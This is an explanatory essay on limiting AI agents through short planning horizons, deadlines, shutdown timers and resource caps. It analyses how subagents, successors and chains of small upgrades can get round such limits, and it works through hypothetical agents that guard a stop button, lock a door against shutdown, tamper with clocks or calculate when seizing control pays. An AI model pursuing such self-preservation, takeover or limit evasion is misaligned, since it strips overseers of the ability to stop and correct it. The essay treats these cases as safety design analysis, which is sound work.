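# Limiting AI agents in time and resources, and how delegation can undo the limits

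## What it means to limit an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs are agents in this sense, and so are programs that write and run code, book flights or steer a robot arm. Much work on agent safety looks for ways to give an agent a goal that its makers would still endorse after seeing the results. Other proposals limit what an agent can do in pursuit of its goal, because the goal may be wrong. Designers can make an agent short-sighted, so that it ignores results far in the future. They can also have it stop after a while, or ration its computing power, money and access to other machines.

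People limit what an AI agent can do in the hope of limiting the harm it can do. But agents can pass work on, and a limit on one agent may not apply to a program it starts or a copy it leaves behind. A household robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry can serve as an example.

### Rewards and discounting

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. For the robot, the state covers what its camera sees and where its arms are, the actions are motor commands, and the reward could be one point for each folded shirt.

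The goal the trained robot ends up pursuing may differ from the reward it received in training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. If the robot earned its points based on camera images, it may have learned to pursue shirts that look folded from above.

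Some tasks fall into *episodes*, stretches of activity with a fixed end, over which the rewards add up and after which the agent starts afresh. Other tasks simply go on, and then a plain sum of future rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

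G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, compared with about a thousandth at γ = 0.5. One point per step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Discounting therefore keeps the total finite, but future rewards still count as long as γ is above zero. At γ = 0.9, a prize of 100,000 points a hundred steps away is still worth more than two points now. In an episode with a fixed end, by contrast, rewards after the end add nothing.

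When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward r₀ counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls such an agent "time-limited myopic". More loosely, a *myopic agent* gives no weight to anything beyond some short horizon, such as one step or ten minutes.

### Why open-ended goals cause worry

A goal is open-ended if more time and resources would always serve it further. "Fold this basket" need not be open-ended, but "Keep the household's clothes as well folded as possible" is, because a robot can't fold without power, and a guarded power supply or a second robot would help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that some things, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

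*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. The paper defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions, not counting the reward for the state it already occupies. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck permanently in one state, as after a shutdown, can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The theorem applies to environments with a certain symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Relabelling the states turns each reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, and some that favour the larger set are left unmatched. Most reward functions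 therefore make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have this symmetry.

Whether an agent tends to prefer having more options can depend on its discount factor, γ. In the simple environment that Turner and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state. If the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, this agent is no more likely to go to the side with more options than to the other. This hints at why short-sightedness might help.

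The theorem is about optimal agents, and no real system is optimal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that later work extended it to some sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a more basic objection. He argues that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The alarming conclusion also requires agents to pursue power until humanity has permanently lost control, and an agent that pursues some power need not go that far. Thorstad grants that training can instil the wrong goal, as with an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But he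 doubts that language models, with their grasp of ordinary morality, would go wrong on the scale required. He asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The logical point is sound, and the theorem does not close the gap. The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because an answer to a question about tumours doesn't show what an agent does when it has tools and a score to raise. But the dispute matters less to the case for limits than it might seem. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing the bank, whereas a limit on what counts for an agent reduces its reason to want the money. If nothing after the next ten minutes matters to the agent, most of what the money could buy is useless to it, so its restraint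 depends less on its scruples.

### Three durations

"Short-term" can describe how long an agent runs, how far ahead it plans, or how far ahead results count for it. How long the agent runs depends on whoever or whatever switches it off. Its *planning horizon* is the number of steps it considers when choosing an action. The discount factor or the end of the episode determines how far ahead results count.

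The laundry robot's running time, its planning horizon, and the delay before the results it is rewarded for can all differ. Suppose a timer on the wall socket cuts its power after ten minutes. The program that chooses its movements works out consequences five seconds ahead, far enough to keep a sleeve from slipping off the table. During training, its makers scored each run by how the shirts looked in the drawer the next morning. The robot does not need to foresee the morning for those results to shape its behavior, because training reinforced habits, such as pressing the collar flat, that happen to make the shirts look better the next day.

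If the same robot has a planner that can look a day ahead, it has a reason to influence what happens after its power goes off. It might wedge the drawer shut or, if it could, leave another machine on guard. A robot that runs for ten years, but for which only the current ten minutes ever count, has no reason to hoard anything for next week. Calling either of them "a ten-minute robot" would hide the difference between how long a robot runs and how far ahead it plans.

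### Where a limit can sit

Designers can put a limit in the goal. The robot then gets credit only for shirts from this basket that it folds before the ten minutes are up. The goal can also include a *deadline*, a time by which the agent is meant to have stopped, whatever it has achieved. A "shutdown timer" does this by putting a heavy penalty in the agent's own goal for still running when the time is up.

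A limit in the planner restricts the agent's search without changing its goal. A short-horizon planner compares only the next few steps of each course of action, even if looking further ahead would help achieve the goal.

Training can also limit an agent. *Myopic training* reinforces each action only for its near-term results. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that such training might produce an agent that thinks short-sightedly but is not enough to guarantee one.

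Finally, the system that runs the agent can impose the limit from outside. Examples are the timer on the socket and caps on how much computing an agent may use or how much money it may spend. The timer works even on a robot that would rather carry on, though it doesn't change that preference. A limit in the goal needs no enforcement if the designers succeeded in giving the agent the goal they intended, but doubts about that were the reason for wanting a limit.

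### Handing work on

A *delegate* is any agent that another agent hands work to. It may be newly created or, like the neighbour's robot, already exist. A *subagent* is a delegate that an agent creates or starts while that agent is still running. A *successor* is a delegate that keeps working after the agent that created or started it has stopped. A subagent can become a successor. For example, a helper that the robot starts in its ninth minute is a subagent, and it becomes a successor if it is still folding in the eleventh, after the robot has stopped.

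A *per-agent limit*, such as ten minutes for each robot, counts only one agent's own actions, spending or running time. A *whole-system limit* counts the total for an agent and all its delegates, such as ten minutes of robot time for the whole basket, however many robots share it.

A per-agent limit does not itself prevent *endless delegation*, a chain of agents with no last member in which each hands work on. The work may be postponed forever. If each robot spends its ten minutes building and briefing the next, every robot stops on time but the basket stays full. The work may also grow without bound. If each robot starts two more as its time runs out, then after ten rounds, an hour and forty minutes from the start, 1,024 robots are at work and none has run over its ten minutes. A physical chain would end when the electricity or parts ran out, not because of the per-agent limit.

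### Yudkowsky's list

Several of these ideas appear in a list that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drew up in 2022. The list covers *corrigibility*, roughly the properties that would keep a system from turning against its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. It is part of an online novel, in which it is the work of engineers from a fictional civilisation called dath ilan. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes the list as principles for a "Bounded Thing", a system meant to carry out one task or class of tasks without destroying the world. In it, Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a better list.

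The first requirement in the full text, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, is that a task be bounded in space, time, and the knowledge and effort it takes. For example, an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because nobody specified how long the cauldron had to stay full, or that a 99.9% chance of it being full was as good as 99.99%. Every subtask inside the system should be bounded too. It should look for ten examples of a thing, never all of them, and should stop thinking when it has an answer or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

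Under "myopia," the list recommends dividing the work into short stages, if each stage has an end state that can be described compactly. A separate instance of the system performs each stage and considers nothing beyond that stage's result. According to the list, whether this is workable depends on the project. Since a short-sighted instance will not look for long-range effects, a separate component checks its solution for them. That component only raises warnings and does not help devise solutions.

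The list also covers delegation. An off-switch on one broom is of little use if that broom can animate others that have none, so the off-switch has to extend to everything the system designs or sets in motion. One reader who took up the challenge went further in his own list, telling the system not to outsource work to other agents and adding "Definitely no children!!!" He expected that a system obeying all his principles would probably do nothing directly useful, at least at first. Another reader thought a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for building anything, because engineers need to know which features would make a system shut down when asked. That criticism is fair, since the list describes what a limited agent should be like but mostly leaves open how to make one. Low impact, according to the text, is much easier to name than to express in mathematics.

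### The argument for limits

The case that a limit bounds the harm an agent can do rests on four premises:

1. Great harm takes much time or many resources.
2. The limit denies these to the agent.
3. The agent has no reason to break the limit.
4. Nothing the agent sets going exceeds the limit.

If all four premises hold, switching on the laundry robot cannot lead to great harm. The argument is appealing because none of the premises requires the robot's goal to be good, but this also means that safety depends entirely on the premises. Short-sightedness alone is not enough. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic does not guarantee that it is safe.

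The first premise is an empirical claim about great harms, such as seizing lasting control over people. Lesser harms can be done quickly, and ten minutes is enough to burn down a house. How long a great harm takes depends on how capable the agent is and what it can reach. The second premise depends on what the limit measures, since a fast machine can do far more in ten minutes than a slow one.

The third premise is needed even when the second holds, because if an agent has a reason to get around a limit, the limit is only as strong as its enforcement. The robot that is rewarded for tomorrow's shirts, for example, has a reason to jam the timer in the wall socket.

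A per-agent limit does not establish the fourth premise. A thousand ten-minute robots can each satisfy the second premise and still do together what none could do alone. The third premise does not establish it either. A robot may have no goal of running past its ten minutes and still start a machine that has no limit, because doing so breaks no rule that applies to the robot.

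## Short planning horizons and what they rule out

A limit needs little enforcement if the agent has no reason to get around it, and shortening the agent's planning horizon can remove such reasons. If an agent running a factory looks only ten steps ahead, it gives no weight to what a second factory would earn next year, so it has no reason to build one. But a short horizon keeps an agent from gaining power only if gaining power requires looking far ahead, and it doesn't prevent harm that the agent can do quickly.

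### Holtman's short time horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives an exact design for such an agent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. Holtman's agent records what follows each of its actions, and a learning system uses that record to build a function that predicts the next state of the world. At every step, the agent uses this function to build a model of the future, which Holtman calls a *planning world*. In the short time horizon agent, this model stops after N steps instead of running indefinitely, as an ordinary planner's does.

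The agent works out which policy would collect the most reward within those N steps and takes that policy's first action in the real world. It then builds a new planning world, again N steps long, starting from wherever it has ended up. So it acts indefinitely but always plans N steps ahead. If the laundry robot worked this way, with one-second steps and N = 600, it would still plan ten minutes ahead after years of folding.

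Holtman claims three benefits for the design:

1. The agent never starts a plan in which it invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. This makes it easier for overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes.
2. A safe enough reward function is easier to write, because a mistake about how desirable far-future events are has no immediate consequences for safety.
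3. If the agent and humans ever came to an all-out fight, humans could exploit its short-sightedness.

All of this assumes that the reward within the N steps isn't a proxy for later outcomes. Chess programs also search a limited number of moves ahead, but they score the last position by how likely it is to lead to a win, so the rest of the game still affects which move they choose. Similarly, if Holtman's agent were rewarded for money in the bank, it would save money even if that money were useful only beyond its horizon. How far ahead N steps reach also depends on what designers count as a step. If placing an order with a construction firm is a single step, ten steps reach much further than ten movements of a robot arm.

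### A cut-off compared with discounting

Discounting is the more common way to make an agent care less about the future. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on general-purpose agents, points out that a discount factor γ introduces its own time scale, 1/(1 − γ). This can be treated as the agent's effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

But at γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight on future rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon more carefully, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of that weight. For a constant discount factor γ, this number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, it takes 299 steps to cover 95% of the weight and 459 to cover 99%.

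The difference between discounting and a cut-off matters most when a distant reward is very large, such as lasting control over a country's resources. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.66% of its value, so a reward of 1,000 points counts as 6.6 points now, and a reward of a million counts as 6,600. An agent with a cut-off at 100 steps gives no weight to either reward.

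With a moving cut-off, unlike a constant discount factor, an agent can change its mind just because time has passed. With N = 10, an agent at step 0 ignores a reward due at step 12, but at step 3 it counts the same reward in full. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes this inconsistency and describes a task in which the agent gets nothing until it first presses a button, then a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it pressed. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 points, and pressing at step 10 earns 0.9. Waiting always increases the reward a little, so an agent with a moving horizon of two or more steps always plans to press at the last step it can see. That step keeps moving away, so the agent never presses and gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 and no cut-off presses by the eleventh step and collects about 0.9 points.

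A simulation produced the same behavior with another kind of discounting. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) compared several discount curves, including a hyperbolic one, which falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently after that. At one setting of this curve, the agent planned at every step to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave to collect a better one, so it never left. The paper describes the agent as "eternally procrastinating". The other hyperbolic settings and all the constant discount factors gave consistent behavior.

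That simulation also included an agent with *power discounting*, under which the effective horizon grows as the agent gets older. The agent at first stayed with the small immediate reward, then began to collect the delayed one, and soon settled into a far-sighted policy. A short test early in an agent's life can therefore wrongly suggest that it will remain short-sighted.

### An investment that doesn't pay

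Holtman's claim about investment is easy to check with a little arithmetic. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an agent makes one unit of output per step and earns one point for each unit. It can stop work for k steps to build machinery that multiplies its output by m. Over a horizon of N steps it earns N points if it carries on as before and m(N − k) if it invests. Investing pays only if

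m(N − k) > N, or equivalently N > mk/(m − 1).

With k = 30 and m = 3, the threshold is N = 45. An agent that looks 40 steps ahead would earn 30 points by investing and 40 by not investing, so it declines. With a horizon of 60 steps, it would earn 90 instead of 60, so it invests. If building takes at least as long as the horizon, no multiplier makes the investment worthwhile.

A discounting agent without a cut-off invests when γᵏm is greater than 1, which here means a discount factor above about 0.964. At that threshold, the time scale 1/(1 − γ) is only about 28 steps. So an agent with a nominal horizon of about 28 steps makes an investment that an agent with a cut-off at 45 steps does not. For any delay, a large enough multiplier would make the discounting agent invest.

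Holtman's claim is therefore correct as worded. The agent won't start a project whose benefits all come after N steps, such as building a chip factory or slowly campaigning for political influence. It also won't start useful projects of that kind. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so no single horizon is long enough for all honest work.

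### A ladder of small investments

The claim sets no limit on how powerful an agent can become if it keeps replanning. For example, an agent with N = 10 might be offered a smaller upgrade that takes three steps and multiplies its output by 1.5. Investing in the upgrade earns 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 points within the horizon, compared with 10 for carrying on without it, so the agent invests. When it finishes, its horizon has moved forward by three steps. If another upgrade of the same kind is available, investing earns 15.75 points, compared with 15 for carrying on, so it invests again. After ten upgrades, which take thirty steps, it can produce 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as much per step as at the start.

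The same agent would turn down a single thirty-step project with the same result. It climbs the ladder because each upgrade earns back what it uses within ten steps, but it never plans to climb the whole ladder. At the start, its best plan contains just one upgrade, because a plan with two would earn only 9 points within the horizon.

This weakens the promised benefit for oversight. An overseer who reads the agent's plan at each step sees a modest upgrade followed by a return to work, but the agent never returns to work while new upgrades are available. In its first ten steps the agent expected 10.5 points and earned none, because it spent the whole time upgrading. It behaves like the agent that never pressed the button, except that its capacity keeps growing. If the upgrades run out after the tenth, it starts work at 58 times its original rate.

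Real upgrades tend to bring smaller and smaller gains, and the agent stops upgrading when the next one would not be worthwhile within its horizon. With a horizon of nine steps, the agent would only recover what it put into this particular upgrade, though a less demanding one might still leave it better off. A short horizon rules out any project with too long a wait between what the agent puts in and what it gets back. How much this improves safety depends on whether the route to dangerous power includes such a wait. Building a chip factory probably does, but collecting money, passwords and computing accounts one at a time may not, because each can immediately make the next easier to get. To catch this, overseers have to track what the agent has accumulated, because they will not see it in the agent's plans.

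### Harm that outlasts the horizon

Holtman's claim about reward functions is also partly right. Suppose a careless designer gives the agent a huge reward for covering a continent in solar panels by the year 2200. An agent that looks ten minutes ahead will not act on this mistake, but it will not act on a correct instruction about the year 2200 either.

An agent that constructs an apartment building might be rewarded when inspectors accept the work, with a planning horizon that ends soon after. A cheap concrete might save time and pass inspection but crumble twenty years later. The agent isn't trying to make the building collapse, but it has no reason to prevent that, so it would choose the cheap concrete. Even an enormous penalty for collapse in the reward function wouldn't change its choice, because the penalty would fall outside its horizon.

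The designers would have to turn their long-term concern into something that affects the agent's score now, such as a load test before the handover. The test then has to predict what happens in twenty years, and a capable agent that searches for the cheapest passing design may well find one that fails later. Or people can judge the long-term effects themselves, or use a separate checking component, as Yudkowsky's list suggests. That works as long as they can spot the flaw. A short horizon therefore makes it easier to write a reward function that deals with distant events the agent might *pursue*, but the designers still have to account for all the distant events it might *cause*.

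Harm that arrives slowly can be quick to set up. For example, opening a valve for a minute can poison groundwater for decades. The argument for limits assumed that great harm takes a lot of time or resources, and for a planning horizon, the time that matters is how long the agent's own part takes.

### Fighting back and self-protection

Whether short-sightedness would help humans in a fight, as Holtman suggests, depends on how long N steps take. People could prepare a move that takes effect after N + 1 steps, such as letting a fuel contract expire, and the agent would do nothing about it until it came within the horizon. This helps if N steps leave the agent too little time to respond. N steps must also be short for humans, as a million steps of one millisecond each would be, since they take less than 17 minutes. Short-sightedness also has a drawback, because the agent ignores any threat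 or promise that would take effect after its horizon. People could not deter an agent with a 17-minute horizon by threatening a penalty next week.

A short horizon can also leave an agent with reasons to start a conflict. Suppose the laundry robot could use two of its ten minutes to make sure that nobody can switch it off, for instance by locking the door. It would then be certain of eight minutes of folding. If an early shutdown would lose it all ten minutes' reward, locking the door is the better choice once the chance of an early shutdown exceeds 20%. If the shutdown were equally likely at any moment and the robot kept the reward for shirts already folded, a shutdown would lose it half the run on average, and the threshold would rise to 40%. If protecting itself took a day, as seizing control of the town's power grid presumably would, the robot would have no reason to begin.

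Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a similar threshold for discounting agents. In his model an agent earns the same reward at every step, and at every step humans shut it down with probability p. At any time, it can give up one step's reward and pay a cost C to take control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds. When C is zero, taking control pays if

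γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p).

With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold for γ is about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to take over. By the formula, an agent with γ = 0.5 never gains from a takeover, no matter how likely shutdown is. Saklakov adds that such an agent may be ineffective at long tasks.

Suppose a hard cut-off replaces the discount factor in this model. At a 1% risk of shutdown and no extra cost, the agent takes control from the humans only if it looks at least 15 steps ahead. If the takeover took 30 steps instead of one, and nobody could interrupt it, the threshold would be 90 steps. The safe horizon therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agent could escape its overseers. These figures are not predictions about real systems, because in the model a takeover can't fail, and an agent without a built-in aversion to harming people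 cares only about its own reward.

### What the power-seeking theorems say about the discount factor

Saklakov, citing Turner and colleagues, says that an agent of this kind will avoid shutdown for "almost all" reward functions. Turner and colleagues' result is weaker, because "most" in their theorems refers to the versions of a reward function produced by relabelling the states, and it may mean only a bare majority of them. The theorems also assume an optimal agent and a world with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

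Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1. These results require the side with more options to contain a step-by-step copy of the other side, with the same timing, and they call such symmetries hard to satisfy. Where the symmetry exists, lowering the discount factor doesn't reverse the tendency to keep options open. An agent has much less to gain from keeping its options open at γ = 0.1 than at γ = 0.99, but doing so can still be optimal under more relabellings of the reward function than closing them off.

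Turner and colleagues' results about avoiding shutdown apply to many more environments, because they ignore how long the agent takes to get anywhere and count only the states or cycles in which it could settle. But the proofs cover only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most relabellings therefore reward staying alive. For discount factors just below 1, Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 still gains power, but they don't establish how often such actions are optimal. It is a conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

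So the strongest theorem about shutdown is about agents with unlimited patience. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work on the same theory, suggests that impatient agents might tend to gather short-term power, while far-sighted agents gather long-term power. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or was trained to. Holtman's agent falls outside them because it keeps moving its cut-off and so doesn't maximise any such sum. The relabelling argument could still apply to each of its N-step plans, but only options that the agent can use within N steps would count.

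Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we can easily prevent shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that these states are all much the same and value them alike. But then we could no longer infer the agent's behaviour from the number of states, and the original argument relied on that inference.

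Thorstad also objects that a relabelled reward function may not be one the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a legitimate relabelling, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard to do without encouraging bad forms of power-seeking. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related criticism of the informal argument that agents will resist shutdown because survival is useful for most goals. To show that catastrophe would follow, that argument needs further premises about situations in which the agent's actions would cause one.

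These objections succeed if the theorems are read as forecasts, because counting reward functions doesn't give the probability that training will produce a particular one. They are less damaging to the calculations about the locked door and the takeover, which assume an agent with a known reward and work out which actions would earn it the most. Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not that agents won't do so. If he is right, those arguments give less reason to give up useful long-term work for the sake of a short horizon, but the danger it guards against may still be real.

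Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He argues that power is, in a precise sense, useful for a wide range of final goals, but that this often doesn't let us rank an agent's options unless we already know its goals. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is more informative when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Few agents starting from an ordinary position could gain that much power within a short horizon, but an agent that has already built up power through a long series of small investments might be able to.

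## Agents with a deadline

In the earlier example, an agent with a ten-step horizon upgraded itself ten times in a row because its cut-off kept moving forward. A deadline is fixed, so the time left shrinks. The same upgrade, which takes three steps and multiplies output by 1.5, is worthwhile only while more than nine steps remain. An agent with a deadline ten steps away therefore upgrades once, then works for the seven steps left before the deadline.

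A distant deadline protects much less. If upgrades don't run out, an agent with 100 steps does best by spending the first 93 on 31 upgrades and the last seven on work. It then produces nearly 290,000 times as much per step as it could have at the start.

Giving no reward after the deadline leaves the agent with nothing to gain by going on, but that doesn't make it stop either. Designers who want it to be off by then have to make that part of its goal.

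### A reward that changes with the clock

In reinforcement learning, a state usually earns the same reward no matter when the agent reaches it, apart from discounting. The *shutdown timer*, a construction from 2022, instead uses one reward function for the task and a second for the moment just after it, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the two.

Suppose the task lasts τ steps and the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. The best and worst possible totals for the task then differ by

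D = τ(r_max − r_min).

At the step after the deadline, which is the last one that counts, the agent gets 0 if it has shut down and −C × D if it is still running, where C is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose.

An agent with this goal sticks to its plan unless it learns something new. Each reward is tied to a fixed time, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best halfway through. Agents with a moving cut-off, by contrast, change plans merely because time has passed.

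An optimal agent with this goal shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C. The proof assumes that the agent has some way to guarantee that it shuts down by the deadline. Let q be the probability that the optimal policy leaves the agent running after the deadline.

1. The optimal policy earns at most τr_max from the task and pays an expected penalty of qCD. Its expected total is therefore at most τr_max − qCD.
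2. By assumption, some policy is certain to shut the agent down in time. It pays no penalty, so its total is at least τr_min, however badly it does the task.
3. The optimal policy does at least as well as any other, so τr_max − qCD ≥ τr_min.
4. Rearranging gives qCD ≤ D, and therefore q ≤ 1/C.

For example, if a laundry robot has ten steps, a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, and C = 20, then D is 10, the penalty for staying on is 200, and the robot shuts down with a probability of at least 95%. If it ran a 10% risk of staying on, its expected penalty would be 20 points, so even the 10 points from perfect folding would leave it with −10. It could do better by switching itself off at once and scoring 0.

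The actual probability is often higher than the guaranteed one. Suppose that each step of folding earns one point, and that switching off takes one step and always works. We can find the robot's best policy by working backwards. If the robot folds at step 10, it earns 1 point and then loses 200. If it switches off, it earns 0, so it should switch off. At step 9, and at every earlier step, it can earn a point by folding and still switch off later, so it should fold. The robot therefore folds for nine steps and switches off on the tenth, collecting 9 points with no risk of the penalty.

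The guarantee is less than 100% because a small risk can be worth taking. If the robot also had a quick off-switch that worked 99.9% of the time and left it free to fold during the tenth step, an optimal robot would use that switch, because the extra point would outweigh the expected loss of 0.2 points.

Standard learning methods need only a small change to handle such a goal. They usually estimate a value for each combination of state and action. With a timer, the agent needs a value for each combination of time, state and action, because folding is right at step 9 and wrong at step 10 even if the room looks the same. The value Q is

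Q(t, s, a) = R_t(s, a) + the expected value of the best action at t + 1,

where R_t is the reward function in force at time t. The calculation ends after the penalty step, where all further value is zero.

### Why a timer is easier to build than a stop button

A stop button causes trouble because it lets people choose when the agent shuts down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, requires an agent with such a button to shut down when somebody presses it, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

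Suppose the laundry robot expects to earn 8 more points if nobody presses the shutdown button, and none if somebody does. It then has a reason to guard the button. Designers could give it points for being shut down, but with 7 points it would still guard the button, and with 9 it would try to get somebody to press it, perhaps by frightening its owner. Only a reward of exactly 8 points would make it indifferent, and the right reward changes with each shirt it folds.

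Thornley proves more general theorems about this difficulty, which do not require the agent to maximise a numerical score. Agents that prefer the button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome they prefer. His second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

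One response is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) describes a reward function meant to produce agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In the experiments, simple agents in small grid worlds could collect coins and press a button that delayed the end of the run.

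A timer avoids the problem because the robot can't change whether ten minutes will pass. The robot also has no reason to slow its own clock, because it judges tampering by its current goal, and a slow clock would make it fold past the real deadline and lose 200 points. But this holds only if the penalty depends on the real time. If it depends on the time the clock displays, slowing the clock gives the robot more time to fold without losing points.

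The timer achieves less than a working stop button would, because it gives people no control once the robot is running. The robot may also still resist an early shutdown if it can protect itself quickly enough. But it has limited reason to resist, because it would lose at most ten minutes' reward. An agent with an unlimited future could have reason to put great effort into removing even a tiny risk of shutdown.

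### Earning money for a day

A less formal proposal gives an agent the goal of maximizing the money in a certain bank account one day from now, and then maximizing the probability that it has switched itself off. A consensus of satellites or deep-space probes would determine when the day had passed, so the agent would gain nothing by tampering with a local clock. The agent might do a lot of damage, but the hope is that one day would be too short for it to end the world. The proposal was meant as a rule of thumb that companies and governments could adopt widely.

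One objection is that this agent merely changes its goal at the end of the day. This matters if the agent ignores the second goal during the day, because it might then prepare to keep earning money after the deadline. An agent that considers both goals from the start has no reason to do this, since money that arrives after the deadline is worth nothing to it.

The goal still doesn't specify how to weigh money against shutting down. The timer's proof works because the task reward has an upper limit, so the designers can choose a penalty that outweighs it, but a bank balance has no obvious limit. If one more trade in the last minute might earn a billion dollars, the agent could skip its shutdown to make the trade, unless the penalty were larger still. Designers could fix this by giving no credit for money above, say, $10,000.

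The agent might also destroy everyone who could turn it back on, since that would reliably keep it off. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how long it must stay off. The simplest timer checks whether the agent is off for a single step, and preventing a restart during that step takes little effort. An agent that must stay off forever has a reason to prevent every possible restart.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They see a danger in temporary shutdown too, because an agent that expects to wake up again might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. This would be especially tempting if the agent had another goal to return to, such as making paperclips. They think an agent seeking permanent shutdown might have less reason to protect itself this way. The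 timer avoids both problems if the agent really gives no weight to anything after the check, because it then has no reason to prepare for either staying off or waking up.

The owner of the money-making agent will probably want to run it again the next day. A copy earns nothing by setting up a profitable trade for the next day's copy, but if every copy did this, each would start the day in a better position. If the developers test two versions for 100 days and keep the one with the higher average daily earnings, they might select the version that prepares trades for its successors, even though they only measured earnings one day at a time.

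This cooperation could break down, because a copy can see what yesterday's copy did, take the benefit and prepare nothing for tomorrow, and yesterday's copy can no longer take anything back. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes why cooperation might survive anyway. If agents at different times reason alike and know it, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. In the essay's example, an agent that refrains from pressing a button can expect that its predecessor also refrained, which leaves it 9 points better off. Whether this happens depends on how the agent makes decisions, so a daily deadline does not by itself rule out plans that run for months. Running a different agent each day would make such plans harder, but it would also give up the profit from honest long-term trades.

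A horizon of one day may also be too long, and for a very capable agent even a few hours might be. Shortening the horizon of a well-aligned agent at first makes its behaviour worse, because the agent starts to use up valuable resources for quick gains. At some point it becomes so short-sighted that it can do little damage and is fairly easy to control.

### Letting the agent choose when to stop

Designers who set a fixed deadline must guess how long the task should take. If they allow too little time, the agent won't finish, and if they allow too much, it may use the extra time on ever more extreme ways of making success slightly more certain. In a 2019 proposal listed in *mild optimization*, an index of writing on how to keep agents from trying too hard, Linda Linsefors suggested penalizing the agent for the time it uses and letting it choose when to stop.

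The agent chooses a stopping time T, along with its other actions, to maximise

U(T) − λT.

U(T) measures how good the state of the world is at time T, and must lie between U_min and U_max. λ is the penalty for each hour. The agent does best to stop once further work improves U by less than λ an hour and no later jump in U would make up for the penalty of continuing.

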